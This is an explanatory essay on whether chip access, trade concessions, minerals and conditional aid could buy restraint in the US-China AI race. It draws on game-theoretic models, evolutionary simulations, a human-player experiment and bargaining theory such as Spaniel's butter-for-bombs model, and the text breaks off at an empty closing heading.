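# Economic Inducements and Conditional Aid as Means of Restraining AI Competition between States

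## What economic inducements are and what they are meant to prevent

An economic inducement is a benefit that one state offers another on condition that it does, or refrains from doing, something. In AI policy, the benefit is usually access to advanced chips, the processing power they provide (compute), a market or minerals. In return, the state offering the benefit wants restraint, such as slower development, fuller testing or human control over weapons. Proposals for such inducements respond to the worry that the states developing advanced AI, chiefly the United States and China, may each move faster and more carelessly than they would like because they fear that the other will.

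In January 2026 the US Commerce Department opened the way for Nvidia, the dominant American AI chip company, to sell its H200 chip in China. The H200 is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reported that the department would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and that the US government would take 25% of the sales. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* adds that a third party must review the chips before export, that buyers may not use them for military purposes, and that China may import at most half as many as US customers buy. None of these terms covers how fast China builds AI systems, how thoroughly its companies test them, or what its armed forces let them decide.

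In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, instead wants the two governments to keep safety talks separate from their economic contest, and she rejects trading chip access for promises about risks that cross borders. She adds that Chinese officials already fear that AI safety is another pretext for holding China back.

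The guiding principle of American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* is instead a ban on selling China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. Mark MacCarthy (2026) writes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that China may not want American chips anyway, because its authorities would rather use weaker domestic chips for a time than depend permanently on the United States.

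In November 2026, Nvidia was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no payment for this agreement, which Bessent said had nothing to do with competition.

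### Inducement, sanction, conditional aid and linkage

The state that makes an offer or a threat is the sender, and the state whose conduct it wants to change is the target. A sanction, the counterpart of an inducement, is an economic loss that the sender imposes or threatens in order to change the target's conduct. Conditional aid consists of grants, loans or technical help that continue only while the recipient meets stated terms. Linkage means making a concession on one issue depend on conduct on another, as when a government offers chips in return for safety tests. Thorbecke objects to the linkage but not to safety talks themselves.

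An export control requires a government licence before a good or technology may go to a given buyer or country, and it can serve several of these purposes. Sam Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024) sorts the American debate into three strategies. Supporters of control would keep the best technology within a small group of allies. Supporters of diffusion would sell it widely, so that American systems take root abroad before Chinese ones do. Supporters of leverage would use exports to bargain for concessions. Chips are an inducement only under the leverage strategy. A government that withholds them only to keep a rival weak is not trying to change the rival's conduct, and would not release them in return for any promise.

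### Why a reward depends on what the target expected

Whether a given licence is a reward or a punishment depends on what the recipient expected, as the political scientist David Baldwin argued in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971). Baldwin calls inducements "positive sanctions" and sanctions "negative sanctions". He defines a reward as something that improves the target's position relative to its baseline, and a punishment as something that worsens it. The baseline is what the target expected for itself when the sender began to influence it. A man who expected a $200 bonus and receives $100 is worse off relative to his baseline, even though he has received money.

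Suppose Washington licenses the sale of 10,000 chips to a Chinese company. The company is 10,000 chips better off if it expected a ban, but 5,000 short if it expected free trade and had planned a data centre around 15,000.

Baselines also change. A Chinese buyer in late 2025 had good reason to expect refusal, so the January rule improved its position. Once the buyer has planned around the H200, a return to refusal is a punishment, even though it only restores the earlier policy. Baldwin illustrates the reverse sequence with two people in a boat. One of them tips it and offers to stop if the other will row, and the offer is attractive only because the boat is already tipping. The economist Thomas Schelling had called this a threat, but Baldwin thought it clearer to say that the first person uses a punishment to change the baseline and then offers a reward. An offer to relax existing chip controls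 in return for AI restraint follows the same sequence.

Baldwin's argument is difficult to apply to chips, partly because his baseline is what the target expects, which may differ from what it thinks it is owed. A Chinese official may fully expect the chip controls to continue, and so gain by Baldwin's measure when Washington lifts them, but still see this as the end of an injury rather than a favour. Baldwin allowed for such disagreements, noting that many Americans regarded their foreign aid as a reward while many recipients did not.

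The other difficulty is that companies and officials in the same state may value an inducement differently. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. Chinese officials had reportedly told some of those companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. The licence looks like a benefit to the companies but more like a nuisance to officials who wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Baldwin himself warned that a baseline is easy to define but hard to establish in fact.

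Whether a promise contains a hidden threat also depends on the baseline. Promising a buyer chips if it tests its models implies "no chips unless you test your models." This is a threat if the buyer was counting on the chips. If it wasn't, going without them leaves it no worse off than before, and Baldwin calls the commitment to leave it in that position an assurance.

The burden on the sender tends to be greater when a promise works, because the sender must then deliver, or when a threat fails, because the sender must then carry it out. Baldwin also expected threats to breed resistance and to spoil cooperation on unrelated matters. He offered these as hypotheses, and the Shenzhen summit of November 2026 fits poorly with the one about cooperation. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met, yet by Bessent's account they still agreed on human involvement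 in military decisions.

### The forms of AI escalation

AI escalation is a step by one state that makes AI competition faster or more dangerous. A state shows restraint when it could take such a step but chooses not to. Governments control some of these steps directly and companies mostly control others, which matters to anyone who wants to pay for restraint.

A larger build-up means more chips, bigger data centres and faster training of stronger models, and companies do most of this work. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a contest essay, counts only about two dozen frontier labs in the United States and China combined, most with ties to the state. A government can subsidise these labs, license them or ban some of their activities, but it does not set their day-to-day pace.

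Weaker testing means releasing or using a system after less checking than its developers would otherwise have done. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as systems become more powerful. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can match or outdo people across a broad range of valuable tasks.) Companies again make the first decision, though a government can make tests compulsory and decides how long to test what its armed forces use. Thorbecke cites a count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside at least one release in the past year. Some of the others may have tested without reporting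 it.

Military delegation means handing decisions about the use of force to machines. A government can order or forbid this. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in 2024 that a human must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and the understanding that Bessent described in 2026 extends this principle to major military operations in general. Defining what such an order covers is harder than giving it, because much AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Brundage, point out that the civilian and military versions are often functionally identical.

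Governments also decide whether to use sabotage or preventive attack. A state might hack, covertly damage or bomb a rival's data centre, or kill its researchers. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, explains that leaders might go this far if they believe the rival is about to acquire a decisive advantage, even if they are wrong. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to give any state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If Fearon is right, leaders who attacked for this reason would be making the kind of mistake that concerns Mueller.

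A sender that wants human control of weapons can bargain with the party that grants it, but if it wants slower training or longer tests, it must bargain with a government that then has to get its companies to comply.

### The goods and who holds them

AI chips are the inducement discussed most often. American Compass reports that three American companies account for over 75% of advanced chip design, while TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture chips for other firms. China is the buyer with the most obvious need. AI Frontiers reports that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which it treats as China's best chip. It also estimates that the United States has roughly ten times China's total AI compute. That ratio is a loose estimate because published figures for Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips to about 800,000.

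Chip-making tools come mainly from firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and Chinese manufacturers need them to catch up. They are an awkward inducement because, while chips add to the buyer's current computing power, tools help the buyer make its own chips and need the seller less afterwards.

Chinese companies can also rent compute in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts this overseas supply at two-fifths of China's AI compute. (BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls.) Rented compute suits a sender that wants to be able to stop supplying it, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant but a seller cannot take back a chip.

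The United States and China can each offer the other market access, since Chinese manufacturers need American consumers and American farmers need Chinese buyers. AsiaOne reports that the two governments have proposed cutting tariffs on about US$30 billion of non-strategic imports from each other, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

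The positions reverse for minerals, because China supplies gallium, germanium, antimony and rare earths that American industry needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported in November 2026 that China's suspension of a ban on exporting several of these minerals to the United States would expire within the month. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* describes the result as a contest in which each country has leverage over the other.

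American companies need money, land and electricity for their data centres. Winter-Levy identifies Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as states that can offer capital and energy and want chips in return. These states can also deal with countries other than the United States. Saudi Arabia, for example, invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese company. Development aid from richer governments and development banks matters little between the United States and China, but it could matter to poorer countries that want data centres or AI services and cannot pay for them.

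Richard Rosecrance (1981) argued that rewards and punishments both work on a target that depends on the sender, but not on an independent one. Possessing a good therefore does not by itself give a state influence. When two states depend on each other, both can easily give rewards but find it hard to withdraw them, and neither gains one-way control. China's minerals push the relationship towards mutual dependence, while China is trying to become independent by building its own chips.

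### Why two states may race against their own wishes

Two governments may both prefer a slower pace with full testing to a flat-out race, but each must choose without being sure what the other will do. A government that races can gain a lead if its rival holds back, and avoids falling behind if its rival races too, in a technology that may decide wars and economic success. Racing therefore looks better whatever the rival does, and both governments end up with an outcome they like less than joint restraint. An inducement is meant to change this calculation by making restraint worth more, and how large it would have to be depends on what each side expects to gain or lose.

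Distrust can produce a race even where the temptation is weaker. Two governments might each be content to hold back if they were certain the other would too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Thorbecke quotes, writes that without better information leaders "will understandably assume the worst" about the other side's recklessness. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got is more dangerous than AGI itself. If they are right about the cause, a government might get further by showing its rival what it is doing than by paying it. Mueller groups openness and technology-sharing together as ways to make the status quo more attractive to a rival than an attack.

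A government may also want to win the AI race. Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs needed to keep their lead, and Goldstein and Salib assume that China will refuse to stay behind. A government can want to win and still take the dangers seriously. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China accepts that AI is risky but disagrees that its own progress is the problem. Reassurance alone will not persuade such a government to hold back, so the state offering an inducement has to offer something the government values more than winning.

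Winter-Levy reports the argument that if exports of chips and models bring a third or fourth state to the frontier, every participant will have less room to test. Companies also race for their own reasons. Thorbecke observes that American AI leaders cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the strongest pressure on them seems to come from one another. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would not relieve that pressure unless both governments also imposed its terms on their own companies.

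## How a payment changes the decision to race

The payment needed to make a state hold back depends on what its rival does. In an invented example, two states, X and Y, each choose whether to restrain or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers stand for how much each government values the result, with X's number first.

| | Y restrains | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| X restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
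| X races | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Y holds back, X gets 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If Y races, X gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. X therefore races in either case. Y reasons the same way, so both race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

### When a third party pays

Suppose a group of other states, worried about an accident that would harm them too, pays an amount b to each of the two that restrains. X now gets 6 + b if both restrain and 1 + b if it restrains alone. It needs a payment of more than 3 to prefer restraint when Y restrains, and more than 2 when Y races. A payment above 3 therefore makes restraint X's best choice whatever Y does.

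A payment between 2 and 3 restrains only one side. At b = 2.5, X would rather restrain if Y races (3.5 against 3) but would rather race if Y restrains (9 against 8.5). In the stable result, one state restrains and takes the payment while the other races alone and gets 9. Each would prefer to be the racer, so both may race in the hope that the other will restrain, leaving each with 3. Donors who fear one state's runaway lead more than they fear a race might prefer to have paid nothing.

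Paying only when both states restrain might save the donors money, but a state that restrained alone would still get 1, less than the 3 it would get by racing. Each state would therefore restrain only if it trusted the other to do the same. To remove the need for trust, the donors must keep paying a state that restrains even when its rival races, which may be hard to defend at home.

### What the target keeps if it breaks the deal

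So far a state that races gets none of the money. In practice it may receive the goods first and race afterwards. The retained share, a, is the part of an inducement's value that the target keeps if it breaks the deal. A target that races keeps ab, so restraint earns it only the difference, b(1 − a). The payment now has to satisfy

b(1 − a) ≥ 3.

If the target keeps none of the payment when it races, a payment of 3 is enough. (At exactly 3 the target is indifferent, and the example assumes it then restrains.) If it keeps half, the payment must be 6, and if it keeps nine-tenths, 30. At a = 1 no payment works, because the target gets the same amount whether it restrains or races.

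A state that breaks its promise keeps most of the value of chips it has already received, because they run for years and it loses only future shipments and support. It keeps much less of the value of rented compute because the owner can close the account, although it still has whatever models it has already trained and copied. Lower tariffs resemble rented compute in this respect, because the exporter keeps its past profits but loses future sales.

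Detection matters as much as the type of benefit. If nobody notices a breach, even a benefit that is easy to revoke will continue, and the target will keep its full value.

The retained share of chips, a, can exceed 1. A state might agree to use its chips only for hospitals and weather forecasts, but if it breaks the deal it can use them to race, and it may value them more for that. When a exceeds 1, b(1 − a) is negative, and a larger shipment makes racing more attractive.

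*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in enforcement of agreed rules, applies a related test. It considers two blocs that have agreed to slow down, and compares possible agreements by how much each would increase the first defector's chance of winning the race. A shipment of ordinary chips does badly on this test. Chips that stopped working after a breach would do better, if the recipient could not disable the shutoff mechanism.

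### When the rival pays

Between Washington and Beijing, the likely payer is the rival itself. Suppose Y pays X an amount b to restrain, and a treaty that Y cannot escape binds Y to restrain too. Y gets 6 − b if the deal holds and 3 if both race, so it will pay at most 3. X needs at least 3/(1 − a), where a is the share of the payment it keeps after a breach. Both conditions hold only when a is zero and b is exactly 3, which leaves X with 9 and Y with 3, the same as Y gets if both race. If X can keep even a tenth of the payment after a breach, it needs 3.33. Paying that would leave Y with 2.67, so Y races instead.

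The deal is this fragile partly because of the numbers chosen. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 9, X would need only 2/(1 − a), and Y could afford the deal with a retained share of up to one-third. But whatever the numbers, a rival will pay no more than it gains from ending the race. The most a third party will pay depends instead on how much it fears the race.

Y can do better by offering something that X values more than it costs Y to provide. A tariff cut worth 3 to X might cost Y only 1, because Y's own consumers also benefit from cheaper imports. At that rate, Y could give X benefits worth up to 9, and the deal would still work with a retained share of up to two-thirds. This is a reason to pay with trade concessions where possible, and not with goods that would make the sender lose its lead.

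A treaty that binds Y but not X is also somewhat artificial. If it could bind both, each would get 6 and no payment would be needed.

### When the choice comes round again

States usually decide more than once whether to race, and a breach today can lose them cooperation later. Suppose the game repeats every year, and each government multiplies next year's payoff by d, the following year's by d², and so on. The value of d is close to 1 for a patient government and lower for one that is impatient or expects the race to end soon. Suppose also that both sides show restraint until one of them races, after which both race permanently.

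Without any payment, a state that breaks the deal gains 3 this year (9 instead of 6) and loses 3 in every later year (3 instead of 6). The later losses are worth 3d/(1 − d) today, so keeping the deal is at least as good as breaking it if d is at least 1/2.

If a state also receives a payment of 1 at the end of each year of restraint, then by breaking the deal it gains 2 at once and loses 4 in every later year. Restraint is then the better choice if d is at least 1/3. A payment of 1 was useless in the single game, where it had to exceed 3, but in the repeated game it makes restraint the better choice for governments with d between 1/3 and 1/2.

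If the payment arrives at the start of each year, the state can take it and then race. The immediate gain from racing rises to 3 while the later loss stays at 4, so d must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. To lower that minimum to 1/3, the donors would have to pay 3 a year instead of 1. If they instead pay a lump sum covering all future years, the minimum returns to 1/2, because the state keeps all of the money after a breach.

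The "year" in this calculation stands for the time a rival needs to discover a breach and respond to it. Suppose a government values each calendar year at 0.7 of the one before. If its rival needs one year to do this, d is 0.7 and restraint holds without payment. If the rival needs two years, d is 0.49 and restraint narrowly fails. The payment of 1 at the end of each period would make restraint hold, even with a delay of three years. These results assume that a state which has restrained for a decade can still race effectively afterwards, which may not be true if power shifts in the meantime.

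### A decisive prize

Many people who worry about an AI race expect the winner to gain far more than a temporary lead. Every result changes if the payoff from racing alone rises from 9 to 30 and the other three payoffs stay the same.

| | Racing alone is worth 9 | Racing alone is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that makes restraint best whatever the rival does | more than 3 | more than 24 |
| Payment needed if the target keeps half | 6 | 48 |
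| Most that the rival would pay | 3, enough only if the target keeps nothing | 3, never enough |
| Lowest d without payment | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Lowest d with 1 a year, lost on breach | 1/3 | 23/27, about 0.85 |
| Lowest d with 1 a year, in advance | 3/7 | 6/7, about 0.86 |

Here, a small annual payment makes little difference, since it lowers the required d only from 0.89 to 0.85. Even that is optimistic, because the last three rows assume that the state left behind can still retaliate by racing, which it can't do if the prize is decisive. In that case, the winner keeps collecting 30 every year, and patience no longer helps, because a patient government values those future winnings too. The payment would again have to exceed 24, this time every year.

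A decisive prize can also make the losing side fear for its sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and a rival that does not know whether the leading state would respect its sovereignty. The leading state can first signal restraint, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. A promise of chips or trade is worth little to the rival, since a winner that ignored its sovereignty could also stop the payments.

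### Rewards and punishments in an evolutionary model

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares rewards for safe developers with punishments for unsafe ones. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever has done better instead of working out their best move.

In the model, two development teams race over many rounds, about 100 in the main runs. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost something and hold its speed at 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The teams share a small market income in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A team that wins after skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The probability of disaster is p if the team skipped precautions in every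 round.

When the prize is large, the result depends on s, the speed of two unsafe teams relative to two safe ones, and p, the probability that an unsafe team loses its winnings. If s(1 − p) is above 1, all the teams do better when they all skip precautions. Unsafe conduct can spread even below that level, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. It stops spreading only when 3s(1 − p) falls below 1. With s at 1.5, all the teams gain from skipping precautions when p is below 0.33, and safe conduct spreads without incentives when p is above 0.78. Incentives are needed only between these values, where the teams would be better off if all were safe but unsafe conduct still takes over.

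Retaliation does not help there, unlike in the repeated game above. Han and colleagues tested a team that starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. Against a rival that always acts unsafely, this team falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so the rival wins the prize.

Han and colleagues then introduced two kinds of safe team, punishers and rewarders. A punisher slows down a team that has just skipped precautions, and a rewarder speeds up a team that has just taken them. Both give up some of their own speed to do this. When p was 0.75 and the punisher or rewarder gave up as much speed as it took from or added to the other team, they found that unsafe teams made up 34% of the population with punishers present and 90% with rewarders present.

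Rewards did badly because they help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Rewarders also lose out to safe teams that accept rewards and never give any. Punishment can work even when it hurts both teams equally. In the extreme case, both stop and nobody wins the prize. Rewards did better than punishments only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient much more, for instance when the giver lost 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gained 3.

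When risk is low and everyone gains from skipping precautions, a strong punishment that does little harm to the punisher still suppresses the practice and slows useful development. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and found that rewards do not cause it. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and that punishments are stronger when regulators can tell early that the risk is high. People who disagree about the danger of advanced AI could therefore accept the model and still disagree about whether to use rewards or punishments.

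The model fits bargaining between states only loosely. It describes a population, typically of 100 players, in which successful strategies spread by imitation, and there is no such population of great powers. In the model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, whereas one state's AI accident might also harm its rival. Every incentive works by changing speed, so a reward for safe conduct also helps the recipient win, which makes it more like a shipment of chips than a tariff cut. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, makes the broader criticism that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all arms race and leave out the social context of AI development.

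### Hostility and the state that is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models states directly and assumes that a disaster harms both. Each of two states has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may rise a level by chance in any period. It can wait, or deploy a weaker or stronger version of the technology. The strongest version it knows how to build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of disaster. At the top level of knowledge, the risk disappears. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if it loses, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

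In this model, greater enmity (e, the harm a state suffers if it loses the race) never makes the race safer and often makes it more dangerous. When two equally advanced states both wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. Deploying a cautious version early might avoid that loss but might also cause a disaster. A state does not benefit from deploying early if e, multiplied by the chance that the cautious version ends the race through either success or disaster, is no more than twice the disaster risk. The draft does not include payments, but compensating the loser, for example by promising a share of the winner's gains, could naturally be modeled as a reduction in e.

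Payment in technology has less predictable effects, because it also changes who is ahead. When enmity is high and the lagging state has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology, it gambles, but it becomes more careful if it catches up. When enmity is moderate, the lagging state waits, and the danger grows as the gap closes. A state too weak to win even by gambling also becomes more dangerous as it gains ground. The same shipment of chips could therefore reduce the danger in one race and increase it in another, even if the recipient kept every promise attached to it.

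Help with safety can also make a disaster more likely. In one set of calculations, with e at 0.3, both states deployed their strongest versions whenever the disaster risk of doing so was below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that was behind held back, and above 20% the leader did too. Technical aid that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would encourage both states to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. Larger improvements do reduce the total danger, and so do small ones when both states are already deploying their strongest versions.

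Stafford and colleagues suggest that combining "carrots and sticks" might be a better response than helping one side catch up or pull ahead, but they do not test this. They assume that a disaster is always worse than losing, which excludes a government that would rather suffer a disaster than lose. They also focus on the least dangerous equilibrium the two states could reach, so real rivals might end up in a more dangerous one.

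An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

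The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had, and tended to do so more when they were behind. These patterns come from unplanned analyses, so they need to be replicated. The experiment also varied a risk, not a payment. Still, if governments resemble these players, a payment may have less effect than calculated unless the rival is visibly holding back too.

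### Political aims that a payment may not change

All these calculations assume that a government will trade its position in the race for something else. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that technology races arise because states want incompatible things. In their view, the United States and China want different world orders, and AI is a means of imposing one. Following the strategist Colin Gray, they hold that an arms race is about politics and that agreements between such adversaries cannot impose meaningful limits.

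They also expect China to cheat. They argue that Beijing supports international controls because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. In their view, American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They do not think inspectors could catch violators, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They want Washington to deny China chips, tools and cloud access unilaterally and to develop AI as fast as it can.

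In the two-state example, if the first argument is right, the value of racing alone is higher, and if the second is right, the retained share is closer to 1 for every kind of good. Either would be enough to make a payment fail. But Dodge and Hochberg write about arms control and do not consider what a payment might achieve. Their main historical evidence, German breaches of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet and Russian breaches of later agreements, is good reason to expect cheating on arms limits. It is weaker evidence that a hostile state will give up nothing, however much it is paid. Incompatible aims make winning a race more valuable, but Dodge and Hochberg do not estimate how much more. Their case is strongest against paying in chips, which a cheat could keep and use.

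*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of the argument for racing but concludes that a country that races to protect its security and freedoms could lose both if it wins. The premises are that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. A rival that saw the advantage coming would then have reason to attack before the project finished. If the state that built the system lost control of it, the state would be threatened by something able to defeat any army. Even if the system stayed under control, it would give a few people enough power to overturn a democracy.

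They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which a state races only because it fears that the other will. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and the 2 must go to the racer for the game to match their description. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Imperfect inspection might provide that much confidence.

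The reply makes a better case for restraint than for payment. In Katzke and Futerman's game, guaranteeing slightly more than 1 to any state that held back alone would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, and the guarantor would owe nothing as long as both sides held back. But they doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, and they rely on verification instead.

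The reply also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe an American government that chooses to build superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it does, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when beliefs about the severity of an AI catastrophe would favour a pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both states, and pausing removes it. The result depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If governments think it bad enough, both states pause without any agreement. If they think it mild, both race, especially when neither is far ahead. In between, either both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leading state pauses while the state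 behind it races.

A payment is unnecessary in the first case and very expensive in the second. If the obstacle is a lack of trust, insuring each state against being the only one to pause might be enough. If only the state that is behind wants to race, only that state needs to be paid. In the model, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, so compensating the loser would also help.

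Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a pause look limited at present, but think rising concern is widening them. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Part of their evidence is a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll is some evidence of what American voters might accept, but very little evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh a catastrophe against coming second in the race.

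## Making the offer credible over time

The repeated game in the previous section assumed that the donors would pay in every year of restraint. In practice, the target may take the benefit and race anyway, and the sender may stop paying once the target has fallen too far behind to race. No court can force either government to keep the deal, so each must believe that the other will still want it next year. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can prevent a bargain that would leave both states better off.

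### What threats and promises cost the sender

Baldwin expected a promise to burden the sender most when it works, and a threat to burden the sender most when it fails. Suppose a sender can either promise a benefit that would cost it 8 to provide or threaten a sanction that would cost it 8 to impose. If each has a 90% chance of working, the sender's expected cost is 7.2 for the promise and 0.8 for the threat. If each has a 30% chance, the expected cost is 2.4 for the promise and 5.6 for the threat.

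Threats therefore look inexpensive to a government that expects them to succeed. *When Do Threats Work?* reports that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the count. At those rates, a threat that the sender means to carry out costs more than a promise in this example, though real promises and threats may differ in both cost and success rate.

A sender is tempted to abandon a threat after it has failed, when carrying it out costs money and may no longer change anything, but to break a promise after it has worked. By then the sender already has some of the restraint it wanted and would rather not pay. Under a deal on AI restraint, the temptation to stop paying would return every year, and voters would see the payments to a rival more easily than the build-up those payments had prevented.

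Threats need a believable promise too. According to CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), academic theory holds that the threat of sanctions deters a state from seeking nuclear weapons only if the state believes the threat, the sanctions would outweigh the benefits of the weapons, and the state expects to escape the sanctions by complying. Governments often neglect the last condition. If Beijing expected the chip controls to stay regardless of its testing, it would have no reason to test more to get them lifted.

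### Why steady concessions can hold

In the acknowledgements to his book *Bargaining over the Bomb*, the political scientist William Spaniel recalls watching President Obama urge Iran to accept concessions in exchange for ending its nuclear programme. Spaniel set out to prove that power politics would doom such a deal, but he found through his model that these deals can last.

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models indefinite bargaining between a state that could build weapons and a rival that would lose power if it did. The state does not build if the rival can credibly threaten preventive war or if weapons cost too much. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions in proportion to the programme's value, and the state accepts.

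A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the target can build a capability for a one-time cost of k, and that the capability arrives one period later and is worth W to the target in every period from then on. The sender pays a concession c at the start of each period until the target builds. As before, d is the value today of one unit received next period.

A target that never builds collects c forever, which is worth c/(1 − d) today. A target that builds now keeps this period's c, pays k and enjoys W from the next period onwards, which is worth c − k + dW/(1 − d). Never building is at least as good if

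c ≥ W − k(1 − d)/d.

Suppose the capability would be worth W = 10 to the target in each later period, building it would cost k = 18 today, and the discount factor is d = 0.9. Spending 18 today is equivalent to giving up 2 in every later period, so the concession must be at least 8 a period for the target to do as well by accepting it as by building. If k halves to 9, building is equivalent to giving up only 1 a period, and the concession must rise to 9.

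The sender keeps paying because the target stays free to build. Suppose that if the target built the capability, it would gain 10 a period and the sender would lose 10. Paying 8 a period forever costs the sender 80 in today's terms. If the sender stops, it saves that money, but the target builds and the sender loses 10 in every later period, a loss worth 90 today. The sender would therefore pay at most 9 a period. Spaniel explains that the two states are sharing what the target saves by not building, and that the sender would destroy that saving if it dropped the concessions.

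A deal is therefore possible in this example when k is between 9 and 90. Above 90, the target would not build even if it received nothing. Below 9, stopping it would take a larger concession than the sender will make. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a blog post about an early version of Spaniel's model, describes the same lower limit: when weapons become too cheap, the target gains so much bargaining power that the sender loses interest in offering concessions.

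A target can therefore gain when building becomes more expensive, as Spaniel (2016) noted in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford. If k is 6, there is no deal, so the target builds and ends up with 84 (90 in later benefits minus k). If export controls raise k to 12, a concession of about 8.7 a period is enough for a deal. The target then gets about 87 and the sender loses about 87 instead of 90, so both do better. Chip controls and an offer to pay for restraint could thus support each other, provided the controls make racing expensive but not impossible.

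AI fits this model imperfectly because a state builds its AI capability in many steps rather than acquiring a weapon at a single moment. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) models a state that arms repeatedly, at a cost each time. It finds that where earlier research predicted war, a "grand bargain" is also possible, in which the declining state makes a generous offer and repeats it as long as the rising state stops arming. But the declining state must also be ready to fight if the arming resumes, and few people would believe that threat in a dispute between two nuclear powers over a data centre.

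### When the target may lose its chance to race

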